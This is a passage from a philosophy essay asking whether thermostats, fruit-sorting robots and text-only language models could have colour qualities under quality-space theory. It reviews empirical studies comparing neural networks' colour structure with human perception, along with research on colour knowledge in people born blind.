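A matching structure does not give the tomato or the crockery mental qualities, because neither is in a perceptual state. The paint chart lacks mental qualities for the same reason, and also because it does not exploit the matching structure. The connection with perceptible properties distinguishes loudness from brightness, and black* from white*.

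Structure greatly reduces the number of these connections we need to identify the qualities. A critic might say that if we have to mention tomatoes to identify red*, we could skip the structure and define each quality by the property that normally produces it. But we would then need 120 connections for the regular circle of 120 steps, and with the structure we need only two. Once we know which quality goes with red, only two automorphisms are left, the one that changes nothing and the one that exchanges yellow with blue. If we also know which quality goes with yellow, only the first is left. A row of greys needs one connection, to say which end is black, and a completely lopsided space needs none once we know which sense it belongs to.

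This also explains how someone can have a quality that no stimulus has ever produced in her. David Hume imagined a man who had seen every shade of blue but one, and who could picture the missing shade when he saw the others laid out in order. The missing shade has no connection of its own, but its neighbours do, and they leave exactly one place for it.

With these additions the structural reading comes close to the dispositional one. The two still differ on the injured woman who keeps dreaming after losing every connection between her visual states and her eyes. She can no longer discriminate anything with those states, but they keep the same relations, and she once used them to tell tomatoes from oranges. On the amended structural reading, her dream state is still red*.

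Someone born with the same injury is a harder case. Suppose her visual states had developed the usual relations to one another, though she had never used them to perceive anything. We could not use her past to determine which of them was red*, and on the amended reading she would have no colour qualities at all. Now suppose surgeons connected her eyes, and when she saw her first tomato she said it was the colour of something she used to dream about. She might be misremembering. But if many such patients said the same, and agreed about which colours they had dreamed, it would be evidence that the requirement of past use was too strict.

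## Machines that respond to sensors

A thermostat enters one state when a room is warm and another when it is cold, and switches the boiler on or off accordingly. It discriminates warm from cold, since the difference between the two stimuli makes it respond differently to them. A photodiode that turns on a street lamp at dusk likewise discriminates light from dark. If mental qualities are simply the properties that enable a system to discriminate, then thermostats have the mental qualities warm* and cold*. Most people would take this as a reason to reject quality-space theory.

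Many philosophers doubt or deny that machines could have qualitative experiences, but the National Humanities Center's *Qualitative Experience in Machines* (2009) remarks that they often express this as an intuition and only occasionally argue for it. Defenders of quality-space theory need a reason to deny that a thermostat has mental qualities that leaves open whether a robot that sorts fruit has them, so they can't simply answer that no machine does.

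### What a thermostat lacks

The argument from discrimination seems to contain such a reason, because Young and colleagues require two types of psychological state, and a thermostat's states are surely not psychological. But this requirement doesn't help with the robot, because we would first have to know whether the robot had a mind.

Berger and Brown distinguish mental qualities from retinal states by tests that presuppose a mind too, such as whether a state can be conscious. But they also describe qualitative states as "richly integrated into our mental lives", and an engineer could check how integrated a robot's states are without asking whether the robot has a mind. A thermostat's state affects only the boiler, while the state that a tomato produces in a robot might affect which bowl the robot chooses, how tightly it grips and what it reports about its stock. Integration comes in degrees,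 though, and a heating controller that also records the temperature and sends alerts to a phone has a little of it.

Another possible reason is that a quality needs a position in a space, and two values barely form a space. This requirement doesn't mention minds, but it excludes very few devices. A digital thermometer that reads from −20 to 50 degrees in tenths has 701 positions in a row. A camera that records 256 levels in each of three colour channels can register about 16.8 million combinations, which is probably more than the number of colours people can distinguish. A defender also can't insist that two values are too few, because the woman who can tell only red from green should still have two colour qualities.

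The thermometer does nothing with its readings, so perhaps the differences among a system's states must also guide its behaviour. Berger and Brown say that without mental qualities it is unclear how creatures could "navigate their environments intelligently". But a thermostat's states do guide what it does. We could also require a system to exploit the similarities among its states, as the rat in the maze does. But a heater that burns twice as much gas when the room is four degrees too cold as when it is two degrees too cold would meet this requirement too, because it uses the order and spacing of the temperatures.

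The remaining word, "intelligently", is hard to define without including too much or too little. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI and Consciousness*, notes that on a very liberal definition even a flywheel is intelligent, since it stores and releases energy to smooth out changes in speed, while on a very narrow one the classic artificial intelligence programs of the 1960s to 1980s are not, because they followed simple and rigid rules. He also quotes a textbook definition of an agent as anything that we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it. We can't use that definition to find out which machines perceive, because it already includes perceiving.

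The requirements are more useful together. A system is a more serious candidate if its states form a space with several dimensions, if it uses the similarities between those states, and if the same states guide many kinds of behaviour. We can state these requirements without presupposing a mind, but they don't sharply separate the heater from the robot.

I think there is also a simpler reason not to posit warm* in a thermostat. The argument from discrimination starts with conscious perception and only then extends to unconscious perception. A thermostat has no conscious perception for the argument to start from, and the bending of a metal strip explains everything it does.

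The argument doesn't apply directly to the robot either. To extend it, we would need to show that the robot's states play much the same role as the woman's visual states. We could start by mapping what the robot can discriminate and comparing the result with a human quality space.

### Finding JNDs in a network

An image-processing network receives a picture as a grid of numbers. Each layer turns the numbers from the layer before into a new list of numbers, called activations. The last layer produces the output, such as one score for "tomato" and another for "orange".

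Suppose an experimenter gives the network the grey cards that the woman saw. Her answers to the same pair varied, but most networks give the same response to the same picture every time. Almost any change in the picture, however small, also changes some activation. The experimenter therefore has to decide how large a change in activation counts as a different response.

Let *f*(*x*) be the list of activations that picture *x* produces at some layer. Researchers often compare two such lists by their cosine distance:

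*d*(*x*, *y*) = 1 − (*f*(*x*) · *f*(*y*)) / (|*f*(*x*)| × |*f*(*y*)|).

The threshold for a grey *x* is then the smallest step *t* for which *d*(*x*, *x* + *t*) reaches a criterion *c*. The experimenter moves to *x* + *t*, finds the next threshold and continues as with the woman, adding a dimension whenever a colour doesn't fit in the row. But he chose *c* himself, and a smaller *c* would give more JNDs.

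His measure of distance also matters, because cosine distance ignores the overall strength of the activations. If one card produces the activations (1, 2) and another produces (2, 1), their cosine distance is 0.2. If the second card produces (2, 4) instead, the distance is 0, and the experimenter would count the two cards as identical although the network responds twice as strongly to the second.

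The experimenter can instead add random noise to the pictures and train a small classifier to identify which of two greys the network received. A pair then counts as discriminated if the classifier is right on at least a fixed share of trials. This is closer to the human test, but the thresholds depend on how much noise is added.

He also has to choose between the output and an internal layer. Suppose that the first layer of a simple network records the grey level from 0 to 100, and that the output is "dark" below 50 and "light" from 50 upwards. If he counts a difference of 2 at the first layer as noticeable and starts from 0, he will find 51 positions there and two at the output. But the output distinguishes 49 from 50, which are too close to count as different at the first layer, so the output space is not just a coarser version of the first layer's space.

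Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) explain in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that when a network's signals only travel forwards, no later layer can recover a difference that has disappeared completely at an earlier one. A difference that only shrinks can grow again, as the one between 49 and 50 does.

Rosenthal builds his spaces from a perceiver's responses, which seems to favour the output. But a network that has learned only to name fruit will give the same answer for two shades of tomato. The woman will too if asked only for the name, though she can still tell the shades apart when asked to. Feather and colleagues note that people can draw on any part of their sensory system to judge whether two stimuli are the same, whereas most of these networks learn a single task.

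An engineer could train an extra stage to read the shade from an internal layer. It is unclear whether this would reveal an ability the network already had, as waking the woman does, or give it a new one, as new eyes might. I would count differences at an internal layer only if later stages already respond to them. The experimenter can test this by altering the layer's activations as a change of shade would and checking whether this changes anything the network does.

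### Whether the spaces resemble ours

Metamers show which stimuli share a position. Feather and colleagues made metamers for networks that recognise objects. They recorded the activations that a photograph produced at one stage of a network, then adjusted a picture of random noise step by step until it produced nearly the same activations. They then asked people to assign the resulting picture to one of 16 categories, such as a kind of animal or vehicle.

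In the first experiment, 22 people saw metamers from five networks. They recognised those from early stages fairly well, but were near chance with those from the latest stages, even though the networks still classified these pictures the same way as the originals. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise. The results were similar for five networks trained on larger datasets, and for two speech-recognition networks whose metamers sounded like noise to people.

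The experiment tested recognition rather than discrimination, but people who can't recognise a metamer as a picture of a dog can certainly tell it from the original photograph. So the late stages of these networks give almost the same position to pictures that people can easily distinguish.

Adversarial training can reduce the gap. Researchers repeatedly make small changes to pictures that cause the network to misclassify them, and train it to give the right answer anyway. This made the metamers easier for people to recognise, but those from late stages of the network remained harder to recognise than ordinary pictures. The gap is evidence that these networks don't have our quality space, but not that they have no qualities at all, since someone with red-green colour blindness also has metamers that other people can tell apart.

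Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, instead measured human thresholds for changes defined by an adversarially trained network. They altered photographs along directions taken from an early, a middle and a late layer. On each trial a person saw the original and the altered picture, then a repeat of one of them, and said which one it matched. The researchers adjusted the size of the change based on the answers until they found the person's threshold.

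People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's early layers than to changes based on its late ones. Kamao and colleagues infer that the network matches human vision less well in its early processing, which seems to contradict what Feather and colleagues found. But Feather and colleagues asked people to categorise pictures, while Kamao and colleagues asked them to match how pictures looked. Kamao and colleagues also varied only the kind of summary statistics that describe textures. They based the unit of change on how much each feature varies across a sample of natural images, so a different unit might change which layer seems to match better.

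Colour allows a more direct comparison with Rosenthal's theory. In *Divergences in Color Perception between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, Nadler, Darragh-Ford and colleagues (2023) asked people in an online survey how similar the colours of pictures were, and compared their answers with the distances between deep neural networks' activations. The pictures included single blocks of colour, two-coloured stripes and photographs. No network predicted the answers as well as a much simpler algorithm, which uses fixed filters to describe each picture with 48 numbers. An algorithm this simple is no better a candidate for a mind than the networks are, so matching human similarity judgements can't be enough for having mental qualities.

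Later studies found better matches, but they disagree about which networks match best. *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?*, by Ehab, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2026), describes a 2025 study in which Nipun Wickramanayaka and Masafumi Oizumi compared 16 networks with human similarity judgements of 93 colours. They found a detailed match only for CLIP networks, which learn to match pictures with captions. Part of their method aligned the two sets of colours without using any information about which colour in one set went with which in the other, so it is a good test of whether structure alone can identify the colours.

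In *Beyond Color Geometry*, Igali and Shamoi (2026) compared 11 networks with the way people name colours and got a different ranking. They used a colour-naming model based on a survey of 2,496 people. Its 86 categories overlap, so a colour can belong partly to red and partly to dark red. They compared how each network arranged 330 colours with how the model did. Two masked autoencoders, which learn by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures, had a correlation of about 0.67 with the model. The best of the other nine networks, which included CLIP networks, reached 0.58.

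Some of this agreement could arise merely because similar colours tend to share names. Let *r*₁ be the correlation between the network and the naming model, *r*₂ the correlation between the network and a standard measure of colour difference, and *r*₃ the correlation between the naming model and that measure. Igali and Shamoi removed the effect of colour difference with the formula

*p* = (*r*₁ − *r*₂*r*₃) / √((1 − *r*₂²)(1 − *r*₃²)).

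The better masked autoencoder still scored 0.47, against 0.28 for the best of the others. The disagreement with the 2025 comparison may be due to the human data, since people can judge two colours to be similar but give them different names.

The choice of layer also mattered. In most of the networks that Igali and Shamoi tested, agreement with people declined towards the output, but the masked autoencoders retained it. Igali and Shamoi suggest that a network must preserve a picture's colours to reconstruct it, though they caution that the networks also differed in size and training data. If they are right, networks keep colour structure when it is useful for their task. Nadler and colleagues found that deeper layers did slightly better in a network trained to classify pictures, although none of its layers did well.

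Rosenthal defines the space using JNDs, rather than similarity judgements or names. Ehab and colleagues came closer to JNDs by testing more than 50 networks around 18 reference colours. For each colour, they used an international standard formula to find the region of colours that people can't tell from it. They sampled 250 colours inside the region and 250 outside, and from these 500 picked the 250 whose activations in the network were closest to the reference colour's. They scored each network by dividing the number of colours in both the human region and the network's selection by the number in at least one of them. The best score was about 0.22, and they concluded that current training methods don't produce human-like thresholds.

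The scores don't support this conclusion as they stand. If *k* of the 250 selected colours lie inside the human region, the score is *k*/(500 − *k*). A random selection would include about 125 colours inside the region and score 1/3. The best network's score of 0.22 means that it selected only about 90, which is worse than chance. That would be very strange, since the colours inside the region are generally closer to the reference colour, so the published description of the score may be wrong or incomplete. The method also gives every network's region the same number of samples as the human one, so it can't show whether a network's JNDs are larger or smaller than ours.

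Other tests of networks that connect pictures with words measure the networks' associations. In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) had 325 people match words to colours on a board of 480, and compared their choices with those of 162 networks. The networks often agreed with people about foods and plants, but defaulted to blue for some abstract words. Spanish speakers overwhelmingly chose yellow for "tractor", which the researchers connect with a popular song. People who have never heard the song may lack this association but can see all 480 colours just as well.

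Similarly, *Color in Visual-Language Models* (2025) reports that CLIP failed to apply words such as "grey" to part of a picture when another part was a colour like red. The network may discriminate the colour well but fail to connect it with the word. A more informative test would be to show two patches to a model that can answer questions, ask whether they match, and vary the difference between them until its answers become unreliable. This would be close to the JND procedure.

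### One camera in five conditions

To compare the three readings, suppose a robot sorts fruit using a camera and a network. Let us grant that the network's states are of the right kind to have mental qualities, that one of its layers arranges colours as we do, and that later layers use this arrangement. The table shows whether the network is in a state with a colour quality under each reading, using the amended version of the structural reading.

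| Condition | Actual-discrimination reading | Dispositional reading | Structural reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying live images | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Running with the lens covered | No, unless it is responding to the dark | Yes, probably black* | Yes, probably black* |
| Switched off with its weights stored | No | No, but it may keep the ability | No |
| Running with the camera permanently removed | No | Depends on whose ability counts | Yes |
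| Fed recorded images | Yes, if a recording counts as a stimulus | Yes | Yes |

When the lens is covered, the network is in the state that dark scenes normally produce. The cover masks its ability to sort fruit, as a blindfold masks the woman's, but this is still one of the states it would use to tell a dark scene from a bright one. That isn't enough on the actual-discrimination reading, which requires the robot to actually discriminate with the state. If the robot stops its arm whenever the view goes dark, it is using the state to discriminate dark from light, so it meets this requirement.

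When the robot is off, its network has weights but no activations. The weights are numbers learned in training that determine how the network would respond to a picture. Since the robot isn't responding to anything, it is in none of the states that could have a quality. It is less clear whether it keeps the ability to be in such states. A robot that needs only a press of the power button resembles a person in dreamless sleep, who can still be said to have a repertoire of qualities. A disk containing the same weights is more like instructions for building a perceiver.

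Suppose someone permanently removes the camera, and stray electrical noise then puts the network into the state that tomatoes used to produce. On the amended structural reading, the state is red* because the network once used states of that type to detect red. On the dispositional reading, the answer depends on what must have the ability. The robot as a whole can no longer sort fruit, and the network's present abilities don't determine which colours its signals stand for. If red* is instead a property of the state, the state still has it.

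This case is harder than the blind woman's in one respect, because a camera is easy to replace, and whether its removal is permanent may depend only on whether anyone intends to fit another. Two robots could be identical inside even if only one robot's owner had ordered a new camera. It would be odd if only that robot's state were red*, which is a reason to prefer the version on which red* is a property of the state.

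Recorded images can give the network exactly the same numbers as the live camera did, and so produce the same activations. It is more natural to say that the network is then discriminating the recordings, as a person might sort photographs of fruit, than to insist that only the fruit in front of the camera is a stimulus. If only the fruit counted, the actual-discrimination reading would imply that the network lost red* when an engineer replaced the live pictures with a recording of the same scene, though nothing inside it had changed. Simulated stimuli, such as the colour patches that Ehab and colleagues generated by computer, can be treated in the same way as recordings.

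Many networks learn from downloaded photographs and have never had a camera of their own. The amended structural reading requires a past connection with colours through one of the system's senses. These networks were connected with colours through other people's cameras. That seems enough to settle which of their states goes with red, though counting those cameras as the networks' senses stretches the word. A model trained only on text has had no such connection with colours.

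### Qualities without a conscious machine

A "yes" in the table means that one of the network's states has a mental quality, and on Rosenthal's view such a state need not be conscious. The robot's skill at sorting fruit wouldn't show that the state was conscious. In *Does Consciousness Have any Utility?* (Rosenthal and Harnad, 2012), Rosenthal thought it plain that people need to be conscious, and conscious of things, to function well. He found it far less clear that they benefit from their mental states being conscious, though he was speaking mainly of thoughts and desires.

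On higher-order-thought theory, the robot would also need a suitable thought that it was seeing red, which sorting fruit doesn't require. Schwitzgebel reports that Stanislas Dehaene and two colleagues, including the higher-order theorist Hakwan Lau, argued in 2017 that a few changes could make self-driving cars conscious. Someone who accepted both their argument and quality-space theory could hold that a car already had red* states before those changes. Someone who thinks mental qualities are always conscious would first have to decide whether the car was conscious.

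## Language models whose internal colour relations resemble ours

A language model trained only on text has never received light, but people have written a great deal about colours, and the model may have learned from this how colours are related. It is the clearest test of the three readings because it could have the structure without ever having been able to tell a tomato from an orange by sight. The fruit-sorting robot had colour structure and used it to respond to colours. The blind woman's visual states also had the structure, and she had once used them to sort fruit.

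A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a list of numbers. It passes these lists through its layers, as an image-processing network does with a picture, and the last layer predicts a missing or next token. Researchers can look for colour relations in the model's internal states, or they can ask the model how similar two colours are. The two methods may give different results. A person, for example, could answer correctly by looking up a table of similarities, even if her own states did not resemble one another in the right pattern.

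### Relations among internal states

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) examined three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. Using data from 51 people who had named 330 colour chips, they placed each of 18 common English colour terms in CIELAB, the standard colour space, at the average position of the chips given that name. They then fed the models sentences containing the terms and recorded the activations.

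The positions of colours in a language model's internal space were compared with their positions in CIELAB using representational similarity analysis. A researcher lists how similar each pair of colours is in one space, makes the same list for the other space, and measures how well the lists agree. The method compares only similarities, so it doesn't matter that a model has hundreds of dimensions and CIELAB has three.

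Eighteen terms make 153 pairs. Abdou and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of comparisons between pairs that the two lists order the same way minus the share they order in opposite ways. With sentences taken from the web, BERT's best layer scored 0.26. If there were no ties, the lists ordered 63 per cent of the comparisons the same way, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance.

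This match is real but weak, and simpler methods recovered much of it. A baseline that only counted which words occur within three words of each colour term scored 0.17. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, scored 0.23.

Larger models did better than smaller ones in that study, but five newer models matched CIELAB only weakly in a later one. Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, tested text-only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They used a related measure that runs from 0 for no match with CIELAB to 1 for a perfect match. On samples of 122 English colour descriptions, the models' best layers scored between 0.20 and 0.26, and their last layers between 0.08 and 0.17.

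In three of the five models, the best layer was always layer 0, which contains the lists for the tokens before the model has processed them. This suggests that part of the match comes from words shared between colour descriptions. Loyola and colleagues averaged the lists for all the tokens in a description. "Bright red" and "dark red" name similar colours, and because they share a word, their averages will be similar even if the list for "red" contains no information about colour. The measure could therefore find some agreement with CIELAB even if the model's state for red were no more similar to its state for orange than to its state for green.

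The match was also three to four times stronger for descriptions that contained a basic colour term, such as "bright red", than for ones that didn't, such as "dull teal". Shared words would help explain this too, but Loyola and colleagues think the reason is that basic terms evoke standard colour categories. Shared words are less likely to explain Abdou and colleagues' result, because they compared single colour terms.

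Loyola and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether a description named a warm or a cool colour. The most accurate classifier, for the Mistral model, was right 96.7 per cent of the time. But a classifier could learn which colour words are warm even if the model had an arbitrary code for each. Loyola and colleagues report that classifiers did best at the layers that best matched CIELAB, but only 15 of the 120 correlations they calculated were statistically significant. About six would be significant by chance at the usual threshold.

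Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley found a clearer pattern in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025). They gave sentences that named the colour of an object to an OpenAI model that turns each text into 3,072 numbers. When they reduced the results to three dimensions, the colours formed a rough loop in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. They had first removed dull colours, very bright colours and some outliers, which makes a loop easier to find. They compared the loop with the angles of a colour wheel, not with data on which colours people can tell apart, so the result supports a match in the order of the hues but not in the number of just-noticeable differences between them.

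None of these results shows that a model uses the relations among its colour states, and without that use the structure is no more than an accidental match. To find out, researchers would have to alter the activations and check whether the model's answers change as the relations predict. Loyola and colleagues suggest such interventions for future work.

### Similarities that a model states

Models do much better when asked about colours. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli, and compared the ratings with human data. The highest correlations they reported were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for colours, 0.89 for loudness, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the timbre of instruments. The figure for consonants is better than it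 looks, because the human ratings of consonants were not very consistent.

The models' pitch ratings even reproduced the special similarity between notes an octave apart. The human pitch data were new, so they could not have been in the models' training text, though the older colour data could have been.

GPT-4 learned from images as well as text, but its advantage over the earlier models was about as large for pitch as for colours. Marjieh and colleagues attribute the improvement to better training on text.

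A bigger concern is that the models received each colour as a hex code, six characters that specify amounts of red, green and blue light on a screen. FF0000, for example, means as much red as possible and no green or blue. A model could compare two codes as numbers without having learned anything about how colours look. The prompts also contained three human ratings as examples.

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (2023), Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues addressed the concern about codes. They collected similarity ratings for 93 colours from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same colours from their hex codes. They also calculated distances between the colours in CIELAB and in RGB, the space the codes describe.

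Unlike representational similarity analysis, unsupervised alignment does not assume that red in one list corresponds to red in the other. Suppose two tables give the distances between the same twenty cities, but someone has removed the names and shuffled the rows. One can still look for the pairing of cities that makes the distances agree best, then restore the names to see whether each city was paired with itself.

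Let *D*ᵢⱼ be the difference between colours *i* and *j* in one set of ratings, and *D*′ₖₗ the difference between colours *k* and *l* in the other. The method looks for weights Γ, where Γᵢₖ is the weight for pairing *i* with *k*, that make the following sum as small as possible:

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

This would not work for a perfectly regular circle of hues, because every rotation would fit equally well. It can succeed only if the structure is asymmetrical enough to distinguish each colour by its relations to the others.

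| Compared with typical viewers | Correlation | Colours paired correctly, out of 93 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 85 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11 |
| CIELAB | 0.71 | 4 |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5 |
| People with red-green colour blindness | 0.57 | 7 |

Random matching would give one correct pairing on average. GPT-4 can't simply have been measuring distances between the codes, because those gave only five correct pairings. CIELAB gave only four, although its correlation was nearly as high as GPT-4's. A high correlation may therefore show only that two spaces share the same broad groups of colours, and the correlations found inside text-only models were not even high.

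GPT-3.5 is a better guide than GPT-4 to what a model can learn from text alone, and it paired only 11 colours correctly. Training on images may have helped GPT-4, but its size and additional text may have helped too. When Kawakita and colleagues showed colour patches to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, it did slightly worse than GPT-4 had with colour codes.

The last row of the table matters most for quality-space theory. People with red-green colour blindness have colour qualities, although their ratings match those of typical viewers far less well than GPT-4's do. The theory concerns whether someone's qualities match the colours she herself can discriminate, which we can't learn from how closely her ratings resemble other people's.

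Kawakita and colleagues could not examine GPT-4's internal states, and they say it is unclear whether those states have similar relations. The best evidence about stated similarities and the evidence about internal ones therefore come from different models, so together they do not show that any single text-only model has our colour space inside it.

### Learning colours from conversation

People can also learn how colours are related without seeing them. In *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics*, Marmor (1978) asked 16 students born blind, 16 who had gone blind later and 16 with normal vision to rank all 36 pairs of nine colour names by similarity. Multidimensional scaling produced a colour circle for each group. The only differences in order for those born blind were that gold and yellow swapped places, as did purple and violet.

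The students born blind agreed less with one another than the sighted students did. Their group's circle accounted for more than half the variation in the rankings of only 7 of its 16 members, whereas the sighted group's circle did so for all 16 of its members. Ten of those born blind said they had not thought of a rainbow or a colour wheel. They had mostly learned about colours from conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

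In *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992), Shepard and Cooper found less agreement between blind and sighted people. All their totally blind participants gave rankings outside the range of people with normal colour vision, though some of these rankings resembled those of colour-blind people. Marmor, who knew of their early results, pointed out that they had tested only six people who were born blind.

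Their results for colour-blind people are more revealing. These participants produced the full colour circle when they ranked the names of colours, but when they ranked the colours themselves, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green. They therefore had two different colour structures, one for words and one for what they saw. A colour-blind man may know that red and green are opposites, but a tomato and a lime may look much alike in colour to him.

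This is good evidence that knowing the relations doesn't give someone the qualities. If it did, the colour-blind participants' knowledge of the names should have restored the full circle when they looked at the colours. The participants' thoughts explain what they did with the names, so there is no need to suppose, as a defender of the structural reading could, that they had the full set of qualities when they thought about the names and a smaller set when they looked.

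*Exploring touch-colour associations in achromatopsia* describes a similar contrast in M.S., an observer who lacks colour vision. When the possible answers were colour words, M.S. associated textures with colours much as 17 people with typical vision did, but M.S.'s choices did not resemble theirs when the answers were patches of colour.

People can gain detailed knowledge of colour from conversation. *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes research by Judy Kim and colleagues in which 20 people born blind showed a rich understanding of colour. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many people born blind also share sighted people's associations between colours and adjectives, such as red with hot and blue with cold.

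But blind people may use their knowledge of colour differently from sighted people. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables but didn't use colour to sort them into groups. Caramazza and his colleagues found that "red" and "justice" produced responses in the same brain areas in people born blind (as described in Harvard, 2019). This suggests that these people have an abstract concept of red. It doesn't settle which mental qualities they have, since sighted people can also think about red abstractly.

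*Non-visual colour* describes interviews in which people who had lost their colour vision could remember and even visualise colours, while those who had never had it found colour more abstract. Hume's example helps to explain the difference, since the man in it could picture the missing shade of blue because he had seen its neighbours. Someone born blind may know all the same relations between colours but has no colour qualities from which to work out the rest.

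Marmor's results also bear on the disagreement between Clark and Rosenthal. If similarity judgements that yield a colour circle were enough to establish colour qualities, her blind students would have them. Clark can answer that he means judgements of how samples look, and that her students were judging words. Rosenthal doesn't need this answer, because he builds the space from what people can discriminate, and her students could not discriminate any colours.

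### What the three readings imply

A text-only model that processes the sentence "Tomatoes are red" is not discriminating colours, so it has no colour quality on the actual-discrimination reading. It has none on the dispositional reading either, because it lacks the ability to discriminate colours that a person retains when blindfolded or in the dark.

A language model can tell hex codes apart, but this does not show that it has mental qualities such as red* and orange*. Suppose an engineer connects the model to an instrument that measures the colour of a fruit and types out the code. The combined system could sort tomatoes from oranges, but a blind woman could do the same with a device that speaks the names of colours, and she would be using auditory qualities rather than red* and orange*. Connecting the instrument would also give the model an ability that it did not have before.

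The comparison with the blind woman is imperfect because a camera also sends a robot's network numbers for red, green and blue, and a hex code is just another way of writing them. One difference is that the network receives them as quantities, so a small change in the light makes a small change in its input. In a hex code, 7F and 80 stand for neighbouring amounts of light but have no character in common. The language model may have learned that they are neighbours, and an experimenter could run the JND procedure on the combined system to see whether it treats them that way. If it did, and its later layers used the resulting order, the combined system would be a more serious candidate for colour qualities, but that would not show that the model had them before anyone connected the instrument.

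Taken literally, the structural reading implies that a text-only model has colour qualities if its states are related to one another as the colours are. Studies of models' internal states found only a weak match, so the models they tested would have at most some of our structure. But on this reading a future model with a better match would have colour qualities, and it is hard to see why someone born blind who knew the colour circle thoroughly would not have them too.

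The amended structural reading avoids this result because it requires both a perceptual state and a connection with colours through one of the system's own senses, and a text-only model has neither. The model's states for colour words are more like the thought that tomatoes are red, which has no mental quality on Rosenthal's view.

### Telling tokens apart

A defender of mental qualities in language models can reply that a text-only model does discriminate between tokens, because it responds differently to "red" and "orange". If states that enable a system to discriminate have mental qualities, perhaps the model has qualities that correspond to tokens.

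The just-noticeable-difference (JND) procedure gives a strange space for these qualities. It relies on small changes to a stimulus, such as making a grey card slightly lighter, but an experimenter cannot shift the token "red" slightly towards "orange". The model receives each token as a separate item in a fixed vocabulary, so it can tell any two of them apart.

If every token is one step from every other, three tokens form a triangle, four form a tetrahedron, and *n* tokens need *n* − 1 dimensions. We can rearrange the tokens freely without changing any distance, so the space has *n*! automorphisms. Four tokens have 24, whereas a row of four greys has two. The distances don't distinguish "red" from "the" or "Tuesday", so we can't use them to work out which quality is which.

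An engineer could find more structure by gradually mixing the list of numbers for "orange" into the list for "red" and feeding the model each blend until its predictions changed noticeably. This would produce something like JNDs. But the model never receives such blends in ordinary use, and the engineer would have to decide how large a change in the predictions counts as noticeable.

He could instead replace one token with another and measure how much the predictions change. "Red" would probably be close to "blue", because many sentences can contain either, such as descriptions of cars, and far from "Tuesday". The colour words might even form a circle within this larger space. But the distances would depend on how people use the words, so "red" and "blue" might be close even though the colours look very different.

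Even if the colour words did form a perfect circle, the model would be discriminating words, not colours. When the woman reads "red" and "orange" in black ink, she can tell the words apart by the shapes of their letters. Her visual states have black* and whatever qualities correspond to those shapes. They don't have red* or orange* just because the words mean red and orange. If the model's states have qualities at all, these should likewise correspond to tokens, and a quality for the word "red" is not red*.

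Words can affect a model's colour space even when the model also receives images. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that in one such model the hues people call "green" were clustered together. A text-only model has only words, without the images that this model could use to discriminate hues.

### Copied relations

Another reply, aimed at anyone impressed by the structure itself, is that the colour relations in a language model are copied from human reports and so belong to the people who wrote the text. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) claims more generally that text already contains the results of people's contact with the world, and that a language model "exploits this grounding without possessing it".

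The evidence supports the claim that the relations are copied. Counting which words appear near each other was enough to recover some of them. Marjieh and colleagues also found that GPT-4 divided the same hex codes differently in English and Russian. In Russian, it used separate categories for light and dark blue, as Russian speakers do. Loyola and colleagues found that the models' colour relations were fairly similar across languages in the early layers. They conclude that these relations reflect how people name colours more than how colours look.

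Language models do not learn everything that people know about colour. Stanford (2025) describes surveys in which colour-blind people and people with normal colour vision shared more colour associations with each other than with GPT-3.5. Even limited colour vision may therefore add something that is hard to learn from text. But the surveys concern associations between colours and words or ideas, so they are not direct evidence about mental qualities.

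Copying alone is not a good reason to deny that a system has mental qualities. A locksmith's copy of the woman's front-door key opens the door as well as the original. Suppose an engineer trained the fruit-sorting robot to arrange colours the way people report arranging them. If the robot then used this arrangement to tell tomatoes from oranges, it would be discriminating them itself, wherever the arrangement came from. Quine thought that some of our own spacing of qualities is innate, so we did not work all of it out ourselves either.

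Nothing in the text-only model applies the copied relations to colours. In this respect, its structure is more like an accurate drawing of a key than a copy of the key. A locksmith could use the drawing to make a key, but the drawing itself can't open the door.

If the woman lost the ability to tell red from green, the space of her colour qualities would change, just as the colour-blind participants' circle collapsed when they looked at the samples. A text-only model has no such ability to lose. It gets its colour relations from its training text, so the discriminations of the people who wrote that text fix those relations. If all the writers had been red-green colour-blind, the model would probably treat "red" and "green" as similar colours, if the writers had separate words for them at all.

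The copied-structure reply explains where the structure came from but doesn't show that it is the wrong structure, so it doesn't refute the structural reading taken literally. The colour-blind participants provide a better objection, because they had the structure in their knowledge of colour words but not in what they saw.

### Sparse and smooth coding

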